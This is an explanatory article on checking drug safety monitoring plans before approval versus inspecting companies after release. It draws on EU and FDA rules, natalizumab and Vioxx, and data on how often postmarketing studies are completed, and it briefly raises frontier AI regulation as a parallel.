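# Reviewing safety monitoring plans before approval versus inspecting after release

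## What a monitoring plan is and two ways to check it

A safety monitoring plan is a company's written statement of which harms it will watch for once its product is in use, with what data and by when, and what it will do if it finds them. Drug companies have submitted such plans to European regulators since 2005, and makers of medical devices write similar ones. A public authority can check a plan in two ways. It can review the plan and ask for changes before it lets the company sell the product, or it can inspect what the company has done once the product is in use. Many authorities do both. Governments now face the same choice over frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because a developer (the company that trains and releases a model) also has to release its product before anyone knows everything it will do.

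### Why approval leaves safety questions open

A regulator approves a drug when the evidence indicates that its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended patients, even though some risks may still be unknown. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module V* (2017) (pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of drug safety) is based on the premise that some adverse reactions will be discovered only after approval. Trials before approval enrol a limited number of fairly narrowly selected patients and follow them for a limited time, as an article on European monitoring plans in the trade magazine World Pharmaceuticals notes. The trial data may therefore not show a harm that takes six years to develop or that affects only people with failing kidneys, and a rare harm may be missing by chance.

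The rule of three puts a number on the luck. Suppose a trial follows n patients and none of them suffers a particular harm. If the harm's true rate is p, and one patient's outcome doesn't affect another's, the chance of seeing no case at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The question is how large p could be before a clean trial becomes hard to believe. Set the chance of a clean trial at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

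For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the harm's rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula for samples above 30 and credited it to Hanley. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom claimed zero deaths or even zero complications in their series of keyhole operations.

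With 3,000 patients and no cases, the limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower or zero, but the trial cannot rule out 1 in 1,000, which would mean a thousand injured people if a million take the drug. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients without a case. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for people who work in drug safety, points out that the formula also applies within subgroups. The limit rises quickly as the group gets smaller. If 150 of the 3,000 patients were over 80 and none of them were harmed, the trial excludes only rates above 1 in 50 for that age group.

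The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, carries a risk of about this size. Patients began to receive it in 2004. According to World Pharmaceuticals, its makers withdrew it in 2005 after three patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare and usually fatal brain disease. Investigators then studied 3,000 treated patients over 18 months and put the risk at about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a trial of 3,000 people would produce three cases on average, but about one time in twenty it would produce none. A trial of 1,000 people would produce no cases more than a third of the time. The drug returned in 2006, with restricted distribution and follow-up of every patient.

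The formula can also understate the possible risk, because it accounts only for the number of patients. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the investigators studied and for how long. If investigators would have noticed only half of the cases, the limit doubles to 6/n.

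The rule of three also helps little with harms that occur without the medicine. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* reports a post-authorisation safety study, which is a study of an approved medicine's safety or of whether measures to reduce its risks work. The planners chose 1,250 patients because they thought they could recruit that many within two years. If none of these patients had a liver event, the planners could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 liver events in such a group, so they added a comparison group of similar size and planned a larger one from another period. A reader of the plan could have worked all of this out before the first patient enrolled, and could also have seen that, on the rule of three alone, 1,250 patients were too few to rule out a liver harm that affected one patient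 in 1,000.

### A description and the thing described

In EU drug regulation, the monitoring plan is part of the risk management plan, a document that lists a medicine's safety concerns and how the company will study and reduce them. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) defines the risk management plan as a detailed description of a risk management system, which is the set of activities and interventions a company uses to identify, characterise, prevent or minimise a medicine's risks. The people, databases and studies the company actually has in place may or may not match that description.

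In up-front review, a regulator assesses the monitoring plan as written before the company may sell or release the product. The reviewer has the plan, the trial results and existing research on similar products, and can ask whether the company has chosen the right harms to monitor and whether its studies could detect them. The reviewer also has leverage, because the company still needs the regulator's approval.

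A public authority inspects a company's safety monitoring system after approval or release, using the company's records, systems and staff to check what it has done. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module III* (2014), national inspectors may examine the premises, records and documents of a company and of any contractor that does its safety work. Their task is to determine whether the company has the staff, systems and facilities to meet its duties, to record failings that may endanger public health, and to provide a basis for enforcement.

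An audit is the same kind of check made by a private or delegated body. People also use the word more loosely, but the European Medicines Agency excludes surveys, risk questionnaires and similar exercises in which nobody independently obtains and evaluates the evidence.

The two checks can overlap, because EU authorities may inspect a company before approval to verify that its application describes its monitoring system accurately and that the system works. The European Medicines Agency treats these inspections as optional and intends them mainly for companies new to the EU, companies with a poor record and drugs with particular safety concerns. Inspectors can therefore examine the system before approval, but they can't yet observe how the company will behave once the drug is on sale and reports start to arrive.

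Incident reporting is a separate activity that supplies data for monitoring. The European Medicines Agency defines a spontaneous report as an unsolicited message from a health professional or consumer about a suspected adverse reaction, outside any study or organised data collection. These reports depend on someone suspecting the drug, and they don't include a count of the people who took it without harm, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises companies to estimate a side effect's frequency with the rule of three rather than from reporting rates, even though this can make a side effect that never appeared in the trials look more common than it is.

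Reviewing a monitoring plan also differs from testing the product. A clinical trial, or a developer's evaluation of an AI model before release, examines what the product does. A plan review examines whether the company would notice if the product did something the tests had missed. A drug's safety does not show whether its monitoring plan is good.

### Four places where monitoring fails

Monitoring prevents harm only if four things go right in turn.

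The design of a monitoring plan fails if it covers the wrong harm, or covers the right one with a method that cannot detect it, such as a study of 1,250 patients for a harm that affects one in 10,000. Execution fails if the company does not do what it wrote down, for example if a study starts four years late or recruits a tenth of its planned patients, even if the protocol is good. Reporting fails if the company learns something and does not tell the regulator, tells it late, or leaves out important findings. Action fails if the people who need the information have it, but nobody changes the warnings, restricts the product's use or takes it off the market.

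| Where monitoring fails | What a reviewer can see before approval | What an inspector can see after release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Most of it: the list of harms, the data sources and the study sizes are in the plan | Some of it: whether the company uses all its data and analyses them properly |
| Execution | Only the promise, the timetable and the company's past record | The thing itself, in study records, contracts, databases and interviews |
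| Reporting | Only the promised procedures and deadlines | Gaps between what the company knew and what it told the regulator |
| Action | Whether the plan ties a finding to a response | Whether the company responded; usually not whether the regulator did |

Inspectors check some aspects of a plan's design. For routine inspections, the European Medicines Agency lists the use of all relevant sources to detect new risks, sound analysis, proper follow-up of findings, and implementation of the risk management plan. It does not separately list whether the plan was worth implementing. An inspector can therefore be satisfied with a company that carried out a study as promised, even if the study could not have detected the harm. A reviewer can make the opposite mistake and approve a well-designed study that the company never starts.

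Neither check does much about a regulator that receives a finding and doesn't act on it, because the regulator does the checking in both cases. An outsider has to check the regulator. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, did this in 2015 and found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lacked reliable, readily accessible data for tracking safety issues and studies after approval, according to *FDA's Unimproved Enforcement of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*.

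Each step depends on the one before it, so strength at one does not make up for weakness at another. If a system got each of the four steps right nine times in ten, independently, only about two thirds of harms would lead to a response (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Most of the evidence on drugs and devices, however, consists of counts of completed studies and compliance failures. A completion rate measures execution. It does not show whether the study could have answered its question, whether anybody acted on the answer, or how many injuries were prevented.

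### From waiting for reports to requiring plans

After the thalidomide disaster of the 1960s, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, most countries set up systems for reporting suspected adverse reactions to drugs. For about four decades, regulators relied mainly on those reports and on whatever studies companies chose to run. Niels Vermeer, a researcher at Utrecht University who also assessed drug safety for the Dutch medicines authority, told World Pharmaceuticals that regulators in this period waited for data and usually did not specify which data they needed.

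The case of the painkiller Vioxx showed the weakness of waiting until after release. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, five years after its US approval. A placebo-controlled trial, which Merck was running to test whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps, had shown more heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it. Heart attacks and painful joints are both common among older people, so a doctor whose patient had a heart attack while taking Vioxx had little reason to suspect the drug and report it. The excess became visible only against a comparison group. Passive reporting therefore had a design failure for this kind of harm, and processing the reports more diligently would not have fixed it.

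The EU introduced risk management plans in 2005 so that companies would plan their safety work early, according to *Risk management plans as a tool for proactive pharmacovigilance* (Vermeer et al., 2014). World Pharmaceuticals links the change to high-profile withdrawals and the growing complexity of new drugs. Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx can't be the whole explanation, because EU legislators had passed the underlying law six months earlier, in March 2004.

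In the United States, the turning point was a 2007 law that allowed the FDA to require safety studies of approved drugs and to enforce the requirement. *FDA's Unimproved Enforcement of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* explains the terms. The FDA may require a study to assess a known serious risk, to follow up signs of one, or to look for an unexpected one when the available data raise concern. These studies are called postmarketing requirements, while studies that a company voluntarily agrees to do are called postmarketing commitments. Every study has a timetable, and a company that violates a requirement without "good cause" risks a fine or a ban on interstate sales of the drug. The law lets the FDA decide what counts as "good cause".

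A revised EU drug safety law began to apply in July 2012, along with the first versions of the European Medicines Agency's guidelines. Under EU law, regulators can now require a safety study or extra measures to reduce a risk as a condition of approval, and the company must record those conditions in its risk management plan.

### When the duty arises, and how anyone checks it

This history mixes two comparisons that are better kept separate. One is between two methods of checking, plan review and inspection. The other is about when the company's duty begins, and compares a study required at approval with one ordered later.

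Regulators can review a study's plan before it starts and inspect its progress later, whether they require the study at approval or afterward. US and European regulators can impose a study years after approval when a new concern appears, and the FDA has a separate power to order studies of devices already on the market. The regulator can review the protocol for a study ordered in the fourth year after approval before any patient joins, and someone still needs to check, three years later, whether a study required at approval is running.

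The date does change the regulator's leverage. At approval, the regulator can withhold the approval the company badly wants, but it knows least about which harms will occur. Four years later, it may know from reports exactly which harm to study, but the company is already earning money from the drug and loses little by being slow. So if companies finished studies required at approval more often than studies ordered later, that would be evidence about leverage and timing, but it would not show that reading plans works better than inspecting companies.

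## How regulators review a drug's monitoring plan before approval

A company applying to sell a new drug throughout the EU submits its risk management plan to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) with its application. According to EMA's guidance page for applicants, *Risk management plans*, the company must later submit an updated version whenever a regulator asks for one or the company changes its risk management system, for example because new information may shift the balance between the drug's benefits and risks.

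### How a harm gets onto the list

The plan has seven parts. Part I describes the product. Part II, the safety specification, covers the disease, the animal studies, the number of people who took the drug in trials and the kinds of patient the trials left out. It ends with a list of safety concerns. Part III describes the monitoring, which consists of routine work, such as following up reports of adverse reactions, and any additional safety studies. Part IV covers studies of how well the drug works after approval, and Part V measures to reduce risks, such as warnings and training materials for doctors. Part VI is a summary, and Part VII holds the annexes, including study protocols.

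The list of safety concerns at the end of Part II largely determines the rest of the plan, because a harm that isn't on it won't normally get its own study. The European Medicines Agency recognises three classes of safety concern. An identified risk is a harm for which there is sufficient scientific evidence that the drug causes it. A potential risk is a harm suspected on scientific grounds, but the evidence is too weak to show that the drug is responsible. Missing information is a gap in knowledge about a use or a group of patients that the company expects to encounter in practice, such as treatment over many years or patients with severe kidney disease.

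Since its revised guideline took effect in March 2017, the European Medicines Agency has wanted companies to concentrate on important concerns. An identified risk is important if it is likely to affect the drug's balance of benefits and risks, and a potential risk is important if it would affect that balance once confirmed. The plan also has a section where the company discusses the risks it left off its list of important concerns, so a reviewer can challenge the omissions.

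With the narrower list of risks, companies avoid studies whose results would change nothing. But they and the reviewers have to judge how important a risk is before the evidence is available. If they wrongly dismiss a suspected risk at approval, only routine monitoring is left to correct the mistake.

### What the reviewers ask

The EMA's safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), assesses the plan. An earlier version of the EMA's *Guidance on the format of the risk management plan (RMP)* includes questions for assessors about whether each additional study is necessary and feasible, whether it could answer the scientific question and whether it would serve as advertising for the drug. Assessors also check whether the company can meet its milestones, including the dates for submitting results. For measures to reduce risk, they check that the company has described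 a suitable way to find out whether the measures work.

A plan can go through several drafts before approval, and companies number these 0.1, 0.2 and so on. If the PRAC concludes that a safety study is needed, it advises the agency's main committee on human medicines, which gives an opinion on the application to the European Commission. The Commission then decides whether to authorise the drug.

### How binding a study is

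The safety studies in a plan differ in legal weight, and EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VIII* (2017) distinguishes four cases. It mainly covers observational studies, in which doctors prescribe the drug as they normally would and researchers record what happens. A separate law covers clinical trials.

| Type of study | Why the company does it | Review of the protocol |
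| --- | --- | --- |
| Category 1 | The regulator made it a condition of approval | The company must have written endorsement before it starts |
| Category 2 | It is a specific obligation for a drug approved under exceptional circumstances | The company must have written endorsement before it starts |
| Category 3 | The risk management plan requires it, to investigate a concern or test a measure that reduces risk | No legal duty to submit the protocol to the PRAC, though many companies do |
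| Voluntary | The company chose to do it | No legal duty to submit the protocol to the PRAC |

To impose a study, the regulator must justify it in writing and state the study's objectives and timetable. If it imposes the study after approval, the company has 30 days to request a chance to object in writing, and the authorities then confirm or withdraw the obligation.

Next, the company writes a full protocol. The PRAC, or a national regulator if only one country has asked for the study, has 60 days to endorse it, object to it, or tell the company that the study is really a clinical trial. The EMA gives two grounds for objecting: running the study would promote the drug, or the design does not fulfil the study's objectives. The EMA does not list feasibility as a ground, but a study that cannot recruit its patients cannot fulfil its objectives.

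An endorsed protocol still binds the company after the study begins. The company must submit any substantial change, such as a smaller sample or a different data source, before making it, and the regulator again has 60 days to respond. The final report is due within 12 months of the end of data collection unless the regulator grants a waiver. The PRAC can then recommend changing, suspending or revoking the drug's authorisation.

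The company submits the protocol after the regulator imposes the study, so when a study is a condition of approval, the regulator may approve the drug knowing the study's purpose and roughly when results are due, but before the design is final. The PRAC can still stop the study from starting by objecting to the protocol, but by then the company may already be selling the drug and have little reason to hurry.

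These rules are due to change. In November 2023, Jonker told drug companies in *GVP Module VIII* that the EMA needed to revise the guideline because a new EU regulation on clinical trials had come into force in January 2022.

### The American counterparts

US law doesn't require a risk management plan with every application. The FDA decides drug by drug whether to impose either of two duties.

Under a 2007 law, the FDA can require a company to study a drug's safety after approval, which is called a postmarketing requirement. Before it requires a study, the agency must conclude that adverse event reports and its own surveillance of health records would not be enough. Before it requires a clinical trial, it must also conclude that a less demanding study would not be enough. The approval letter describes each required study and typically gives dates by which the company will submit the final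 protocol, complete the study and submit the final report. The company reports on its progress every year.

Anyone with access to the letter can use the milestone dates to see whether a study is late, and at which stage. The final protocol is often due months after approval, as it is for many imposed studies in the EU, so the dates don't guarantee that the study was well designed when the drug was approved.

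The FDA can also require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a programme for using a drug more safely, if it judges that the drug's benefits would outweigh its risks only with such a programme. Some programmes consist of a leaflet for patients or a plan for informing doctors. Under the strictest programmes, only certified doctors and pharmacies may prescribe or dispense the drug, and patients may have to join a registry or have regular tests. The closest EU equivalent is Part V of the risk management plan.

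A REMS also has deadlines, but they are for assessing the programme. For a new drug, the company must do this at least three times, at 18 months and three years after the FDA first approves the programme and again in the seventh year. A REMS can reduce harm from a known risk even if nobody learns anything new about the drug, whereas a postmarketing requirement only produces information.

### Natalizumab and a rare brain infection

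Natalizumab (Tysabri), a multiple sclerosis drug, went through both systems. The EU authorised it on 27 June 2006, according to EMA's *Assessment report for TYSABRI* (2010). Its makers had already withdrawn it once because of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection, so under today's risk categories PML would have been an identified risk from the start. But the estimated risk of about 1 in 1,000 came from an 18-month study, and the risk from longer use was what a risk management plan calls missing information.

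The Tysabri Observational Program, which followed patients in ordinary care in many countries, was meant to help fill the gap. In its bulletin *Natalizumab (Tysabri▼)* (2010), the MHRA, the UK drug regulator, described the program as a worldwide study of long-term safety that was still recruiting in March 2010, and told doctors that the risk of PML rose after two years of treatment. The EMA was also reviewing the drug by then, and attributed its concern to continued reports of PML as more patients took it for longer.

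Case reports worked better for natalizumab than they had for Vioxx. PML is so rare in people with multiple sclerosis who don't take drugs of this kind that a doctor who saw a case had strong reason to suspect natalizumab. Part II of a risk management plan also includes an estimate of how many people have taken the drug, which case reports don't provide.

The final report of a long-term risk study is also due years after approval, even if everyone keeps to the timetable. Suppose a company submits a protocol on the day its drug is approved. Review takes four months, recruitment takes two years and the researchers follow the last patient for three years. The final report is due 12 months later, six years and four months after approval. If these rules and this timetable had applied to natalizumab from June 2006, the report would have been due in October 2012, more than two and a half years after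 the UK regulator's warning. Interim results can shorten the wait, and the EMA allows regulators to act on them in urgent cases.

Once regulators knew more about who was at risk, they could make the precautions more specific. EMA's *Tysabri* (2016) advised doctors to consider more frequent brain scans for patients at higher risk. The criteria for higher risk in a related EMA statement (2016) included more than two years of treatment, combined with either earlier use of an immunosuppressant or a high level of antibodies to the JC virus, which causes PML. These patients should continue treatment only if the benefits outweigh the risks.

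Biogen's *European Union (EU) Risk Management Plan (RMP) for Tysabri (natalizumab)* (2025) had reached version 33.0 by May 2025. It runs to 59 pages and includes a table of ongoing and planned studies with due dates. Its summary separates studies that are conditions of approval from the others. Biogen prepared this version because it wanted patients to be able to inject the drug themselves or have a caregiver do it. A health professional who might notice the first signs of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML) would then no longer be present, so Biogen proposed a checklist of symptoms to go through before every injection. Patients with any of the symptoms should not inject and should contact the prescriber immediately. The regulators had approved version 32.0 in August 2024 and were still assessing version 32.2 when Biogen signed off version 33.0.

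In the United States, natalizumab has a strict REMS. Only doctors, infusion centres and pharmacies enrolled in a programme called TOUCH may prescribe, give or dispense it, and patients must enrol too. Such controls are harder to set up once a drug is in general use.

Natalizumab is an unusually favourable case for planning safety monitoring. Its main danger was known before the EU approved it, the harm was distinctive, and the drug had already been off the market once, which gave the company a strong reason to take monitoring seriously. A reviewer can't count on these conditions for a new drug whose worst harm is still unknown.

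### What protocol review changes

The minutes of the PRAC's monthly meetings give some idea of what reviewers object to. Engel, Almas and colleagues, in *Lessons learned on the design and the conduct of Post-Authorization Safety Studies* (2017), went through the minutes from July 2012 to July 2015 and found 189 study protocols, which the committee had reviewed a total of 353 times. Regulators had imposed 58 of these studies. Companies submitted the other 131 protocols without being legally required to.

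In 37% of the minutes that included comments, reviewers raised problems with the study's design, and in 30% they questioned its feasibility, including whether the way it selected patients would bias the results. They raised problems with the choice of data source or patients in 22%, and with an inadequate analysis plan in 22%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one set of comments could raise several problems. These kinds of faults are easiest to fix before a study begins. If a company has enrolled patients at the wrong clinics for three years, an inspector can point out the mistake but can't recover the lost time.

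It is much less clear how often the committee found such faults, because the EMA published its feedback for only 31% of the reviews. The share was 56% for imposed studies but only 16% for the others, and the gaps grew over the three years. If 37% of the published reviews contained an objection to the design, the figure for all 353 reviews could range from about 11%, if none of the unpublished ones did, to about 80%, if all of them did.

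For imposed studies, the average time between a protocol's first and last appearance in the minutes fell from 10 months in the first year to 4 months in the third, and the median number of review rounds fell from three to two. Companies may have learned what the committee wanted, or the committee may have become quicker or more lenient. The figures are based on about 31 protocols, and the researchers often had to infer approval from a protocol's appearance in a public register or from a gap of more than a year without another review.

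The length of the study period probably also exaggerates the fall. *Lessons learned on the design and the conduct* (Almas, 2017), the master's thesis behind the article, grouped protocols by the year they were first submitted. A protocol first submitted in January 2015 apparently counted only if its review had finished by July, so slow reviews from the third year tended to drop out, while those from the first year had at least two years to finish and be counted.

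Engel and colleagues could read 57 protocols in full, and these were often weak. Thirty-seven (65%) had no comparison group. The EMA notes that such a study can measure how often a harm occurs but cannot show whether the drug is associated with it. Only two protocols stated a hypothesis to test. Among the studies that enrolled patients, the median size was 1,000, which by the rule of three could rule out only harms more common than about 1 in 333. A quarter had 300 patients or fewer and could, at best, rule out only harms more common than 1 in 100.

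Some of these studies didn't need a comparison group. A survey of whether doctors have read a warning can do without one, as can a count of a harm that hardly ever occurs in untreated patients. Engel and colleagues accepted that each design had to be judged by the question it was meant to answer. But they found that most protocols gave little reasoning for their methods and didn't discuss their limitations, which makes it hard for a reviewer to tell whether an omission was justified. Five of the six researchers worked for QuintilesIMS, which sells research services to drug makers, although the study had no outside funding.

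The weakness extended to studies of whether precautions worked. Almas examined 18 protocols with that aim and found that most did not specify how to judge success. A third had only that aim and relied on questionnaires about what people knew and what they said they did. A company could complete such a study on time without establishing whether fewer patients were harmed or what result would count as failure.

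Many of the 57 protocols may have been final versions, because the EMA asks companies to put a protocol in the public register once they have finalised it. But the researchers did not compare drafts with final versions, so their figures don't show whether the PRAC should have stopped the 37 studies without a comparison group. Its reviewers may have missed the problem, accepted the company's reasons or already improved a worse design. An objection also doesn't prove that the study got better. The company may have added a paragraph of justification without changing the method, or agreed to a better design and then failed to carry it out.

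In a direct test, independent experts would rate the first draft of each protocol and the version the committee endorsed, without knowing which was which. Outsiders would struggle to run this test. Since October 2023 the EMA has published the main body of risk management plans for drugs authorised across the EU, along with annexes 4 and 6, but not annex 3, which contains the study protocols. Many of the final protocols are in the public register, but the rejected drafts would have to come from the companies or the agency.

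## Whether approved drug plans were carried out and answered the safety questions

After a regulator accepts a study, the company still has to do it, and the United States publishes detailed figures on whether companies do. According to FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, published in April 2026, drug companies had 1,636 open postmarketing requirements on 30 September 2024, of which 1,147 (70%) were on schedule. Eglovitch (2026) wrote in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* that most manufacturers had met their requirements.

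A requirement stays open until the FDA accepts the company's final report or drops the requirement, so none of the 1,636 open requirements had yet been met. Of the 1,147 on schedule, 346 were in progress, and for 185 the company had submitted a final report and was waiting for the FDA's decision. The other 616, more than half, were "pending", meaning the study had not begun and was not yet due to begin.

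Pending studies aren't late, but they don't show whether companies follow through. Excluding them leaves 1,020 requirements that had either begun or missed a date, and 489 of those (48%) were behind schedule.

Both percentages are snapshots of studies at one point in time, not completion rates. Late studies stay in the count longer than those that finish on time, which makes companies look slower than they are. Pending studies have the opposite effect, making companies look more punctual.

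The figures also depend on progress reports from the companies. In fiscal 2024, 750 of these were due, 66 arrived late and 101 (13%) never arrived. If a report is missing, the FDA classifies the study by the latest information it has, so a study that has since stalled can still count as on schedule. Commenting on a similar shortfall in 2020 in CenterWatch's *Nearly One-Quarter of Postmarket Trial Reports Were Late or Not Filed*, Lindsay McNair, chief medical officer of the clinical trials company WCG, pointed out that a company could be late with its paperwork and on time with its study. Without the paperwork, however, the FDA can't tell whether the study is on time.

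Only 885 of the 1,636 requirements are safety studies under the 2007 law. Most of the others are studies in children, which were the most likely to be behind schedule, at 41%, even though the FDA can extend their deadlines and then treats the new date as the original one. Among the safety studies, 25% were behind schedule, or 40% excluding those still pending.

### Why completion rates differ so much

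Following all the requirements from a single year is more informative. The FDA set 316 requirements in fiscal 2018, and six to seven years later their completion rate depended heavily on the definition of completion.

| What counts as completed | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The FDA has accepted the final report | 112 of 316 | 35% |
| The FDA has accepted the final report or is still reviewing it | 131 of 316 | 41% |
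| The FDA has accepted the final report, not counting requirements it dropped | 112 of 252 | 44% |
| The FDA has closed the requirement, either by accepting the report or by dropping it | 176 of 316 | 56% |

Another 75 studies (24%) were delayed. The remaining 46 were in progress and on schedule, or not yet due to start.

The last definition is the most generous, and the FDA used "completed" in that sense in earlier reports. The agency "releases" a company from a requirement if the study is no longer feasible or useful, or if the company has formally withdrawn the drug's application. Dropping a study that can't recruit patients may be sensible, but its safety question may still need an answer.

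The same ambiguity affects another reassuring figure, the share of older studies that are now closed. Congress requires the FDA to report each year on studies that were already open when the 2007 law was signed. There were also 1,636 of these, by coincidence, and 98% are now closed, according to FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*. Of the 1,553 handled by the agency's main drug centre, 72% were closed as fulfilled and 26% as released.

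The FDA was also responsible for some of the delay. At the first of these reviews, it had received final reports for 565 of the centre's 1,551 studies but had not yet ruled on them. By the fourth review, that number had fallen to 113. Some of the early rise in fulfilled studies therefore came from the agency clearing this backlog.

In *Strengthening Confidence in Drug Approval* (2025), a set of slides on work then under peer review, Maximilian Siebert, a researcher at Harvard Medical School, counted only safety requirements that were already due. For 420 drugs approved from 2016 to 2024, companies should have completed 470 requirements by the end of 2024. They had completed 345 (73%), but only 157 (33%) on time. The 73% is about twice the 35% in the table, partly because Siebert excluded studies that weren't due yet and partly because he left out the children's studies.

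In July 2026, Siebert and colleagues published a higher figure in *JAMA Network Open*. Companies had completed 76 of 88 trials (86%) by the end of 2023, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*. The sample was 370 drugs approved from 2016 to 2023, but the 88 trials were for only 59 of them. The FDA has set about 300 requirements a year since 2018, so the 88 trials are a small selection of what it required. They test effectiveness as well as safety, and a trial that finished three years late counts as completed.

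The slides are a better guide than the article or the FDA's 70% to whether companies will carry out an approved safety plan, because they cover only safety studies that should already have finished. The slides' preliminary figures show that companies complete about three quarters of the studies they promise, and a third of the promised studies on time.

Older research is less favourable. *New Drug Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments in the US* (Moneer, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 27 articles along with government reports. It found that companies completed at most two thirds of their legal requirements and at most two thirds of their voluntary commitments, with a higher rate for the voluntary ones. The FDA's 2018 cohort shows the same pattern, with companies fulfilling 69% of commitments and 35% of requirements.

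If legal force made companies finish their studies, one would expect the opposite. The most likely explanation is that the two groups contain different studies. Companies can decline a hard study if it is voluntary, and a required study in children may have to wait for safety data from adults. The legal force was also weaker than it looked. By 2022 the FDA had never fined a company for missing a requirement, and Wayne Pines, a healthcare consultant, told CenterWatch that the agency's staff probably could not fine companies at scale.

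There is little sign of improvement. *FDA's Unimproved Enforcement of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* compared requirements and commitments from 2011–2014 with those from 2009–2010 and found no overall change. The FDA had closed 52% of the requirements from fiscal 2014 four to five years after setting them, but only 43% of those from fiscal 2020 after the same interval. The pandemic probably slowed the later group, and the mix of studies may have changed.

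### Whether the studies settled anything

A company can finish a study without answering the safety question that prompted it. *Risk management plans as a tool for proactive pharmacovigilance* covered 48 drugs newly approved in Europe. Five years after approval, companies and regulators had resolved 20.7% of the safety uncertainties that existed at approval, but they had added new ones at a similar rate, so the total stayed about the same.

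The low figure doesn't prove that the studies were bad. Five years is too short to settle a question about ten years of treatment, and a new entry may mean that monitoring worked by finding something nobody had suspected. The figure also can't show how much the plans contributed, because there was no comparison with drugs that had no plan.

The finding is also old. The article dates from 2014 and includes five years of follow-up, so the drugs must all have been approved by 2009, before the stronger EU law of 2012 and the 2017 guideline for companies to concentrate on important concerns. Since that guideline, a company has been able to remove a concern from the list without new evidence if it no longer seems important enough. A repeat of the study today might therefore find more uncertainties "resolved" even if nobody had learned more.

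There is some evidence that US regulators use the results. In *A descriptive analysis of postmarketing requirement studies and clinical trials*, Choi, Etchey and colleagues (2024) used the FDA's internal records to examine 1,079 safety requirements from 2013 to 2019. Of the 339 that companies had fulfilled, 180 (53%) led to a change in the drug's labelling, the official information for doctors and patients.

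This is one of the few figures that covers every step from a plan to an action. However, it leaves out the 59% of requirements that were still open and others from which the FDA had released companies, so the 180 changes amount to 17% of all the requirements in the sample. Label changes are also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a study that usefully rules out a suspected harm may need no change, and a new warning may not affect what doctors prescribe.

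Choi and colleagues also reported that companies took a median of 690 days to submit results for clinical trials and 483 days for other studies. Those medians cover only the studies that had finished. More than half of the requirements were still open, so the typical time for all of them will be longer.

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), an article in JAMA Internal Medicine, compared drugs approved before and after the 2007 law. Of the 560 drugs studied, all approved from 2001 to 2019, 23% had at least one safety action, such as a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a safety communication, according to the journal AJMC. The law was not associated with a difference in the time to a drug's first safety action. But among drugs that had an action within five years of approval, it came sooner for those approved after the law took effect.

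In the article, when the FDA had required a safety study at approval, the time to the first safety action was 0.35 times as long as when it had not (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.80). The studies may have found harms early, but the FDA requires a study when it already suspects a serious risk, and drugs under suspicion would probably have received warnings sooner anyway. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether the required study supplied the evidence for each action. If most of the warnings came from case reports, the requirement was mainly a sign of the FDA's suspicion.

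Doctors can often read the trial results themselves, though less often for safety trials. Al-Faruque reported that, of the completed trials in Siebert and colleagues' article, companies had published 94% of those on efficacy and 75% of those on safety.

### Whether the precautions worked

Many plans include precautions as well as studies, and the precautions have to be evaluated to see whether they reduce harm. This evaluation is slow in the EU. Essink, Zomerdijk and colleagues (2023), in *Duration of Effectiveness Evaluation of Additional Risk Minimisation Measures*, looked at 526 medicines authorised between July 2012 and December 2021. Regulators wanted precautions beyond the standard label and leaflet for 134 of them, nearly always educational material for doctors or patients. Only 63 of the 134 had a study planned at approval to test whether the precautions worked. For the others, companies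 planned to rely on routine monitoring, such as analysing spontaneous reports.

For a medicine with a planned evaluation, the probability that the company had finished it and the PRAC had assessed it within five years of approval was 20.7%. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.8% to 32.6%. It matches the percentage in the study of 48 drugs only by coincidence, since that percentage is a share of uncertainties.

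EU regulators decide at five years whether to renew a medicine's authorisation, so in about four cases out of five they would have to decide without the finished evaluation of the medicine's precautions.

Companies planned to take a median of 45 months from approval to final report. Of the 42 studies that should have been complete by April 2022, 34 (81%) missed their date by more than three months, and a study had a 55% chance of finishing within two years of its planned date. Some of the delay was not the companies' fault. Essink and colleagues measured time from approval, but a medicine may reach patients much later if, for example, a country takes time to agree to pay for it. They also suggested that companies had little incentive to hurry a study that might produce bad news about their product.

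In earlier research, by contrast, 21 of 24 studies met the agreed deadline. That sample contained only completed studies, and the deadline had been postponed for eight of them. If a regulator postpones a deadline whenever a company has a good reason, its compliance figures will look good even though the answers arrive late.

The faster studies were less informative. Surveys and other one-off studies had a 37% chance of being completed and assessed within five years, compared with 10% for studies that followed people over time. But surveys don't measure harm, and only 20 of the 77 evaluation studies measured a safety outcome, such as how often patients were harmed. A regulator that judged companies only by completion rates would encourage them to choose surveys.

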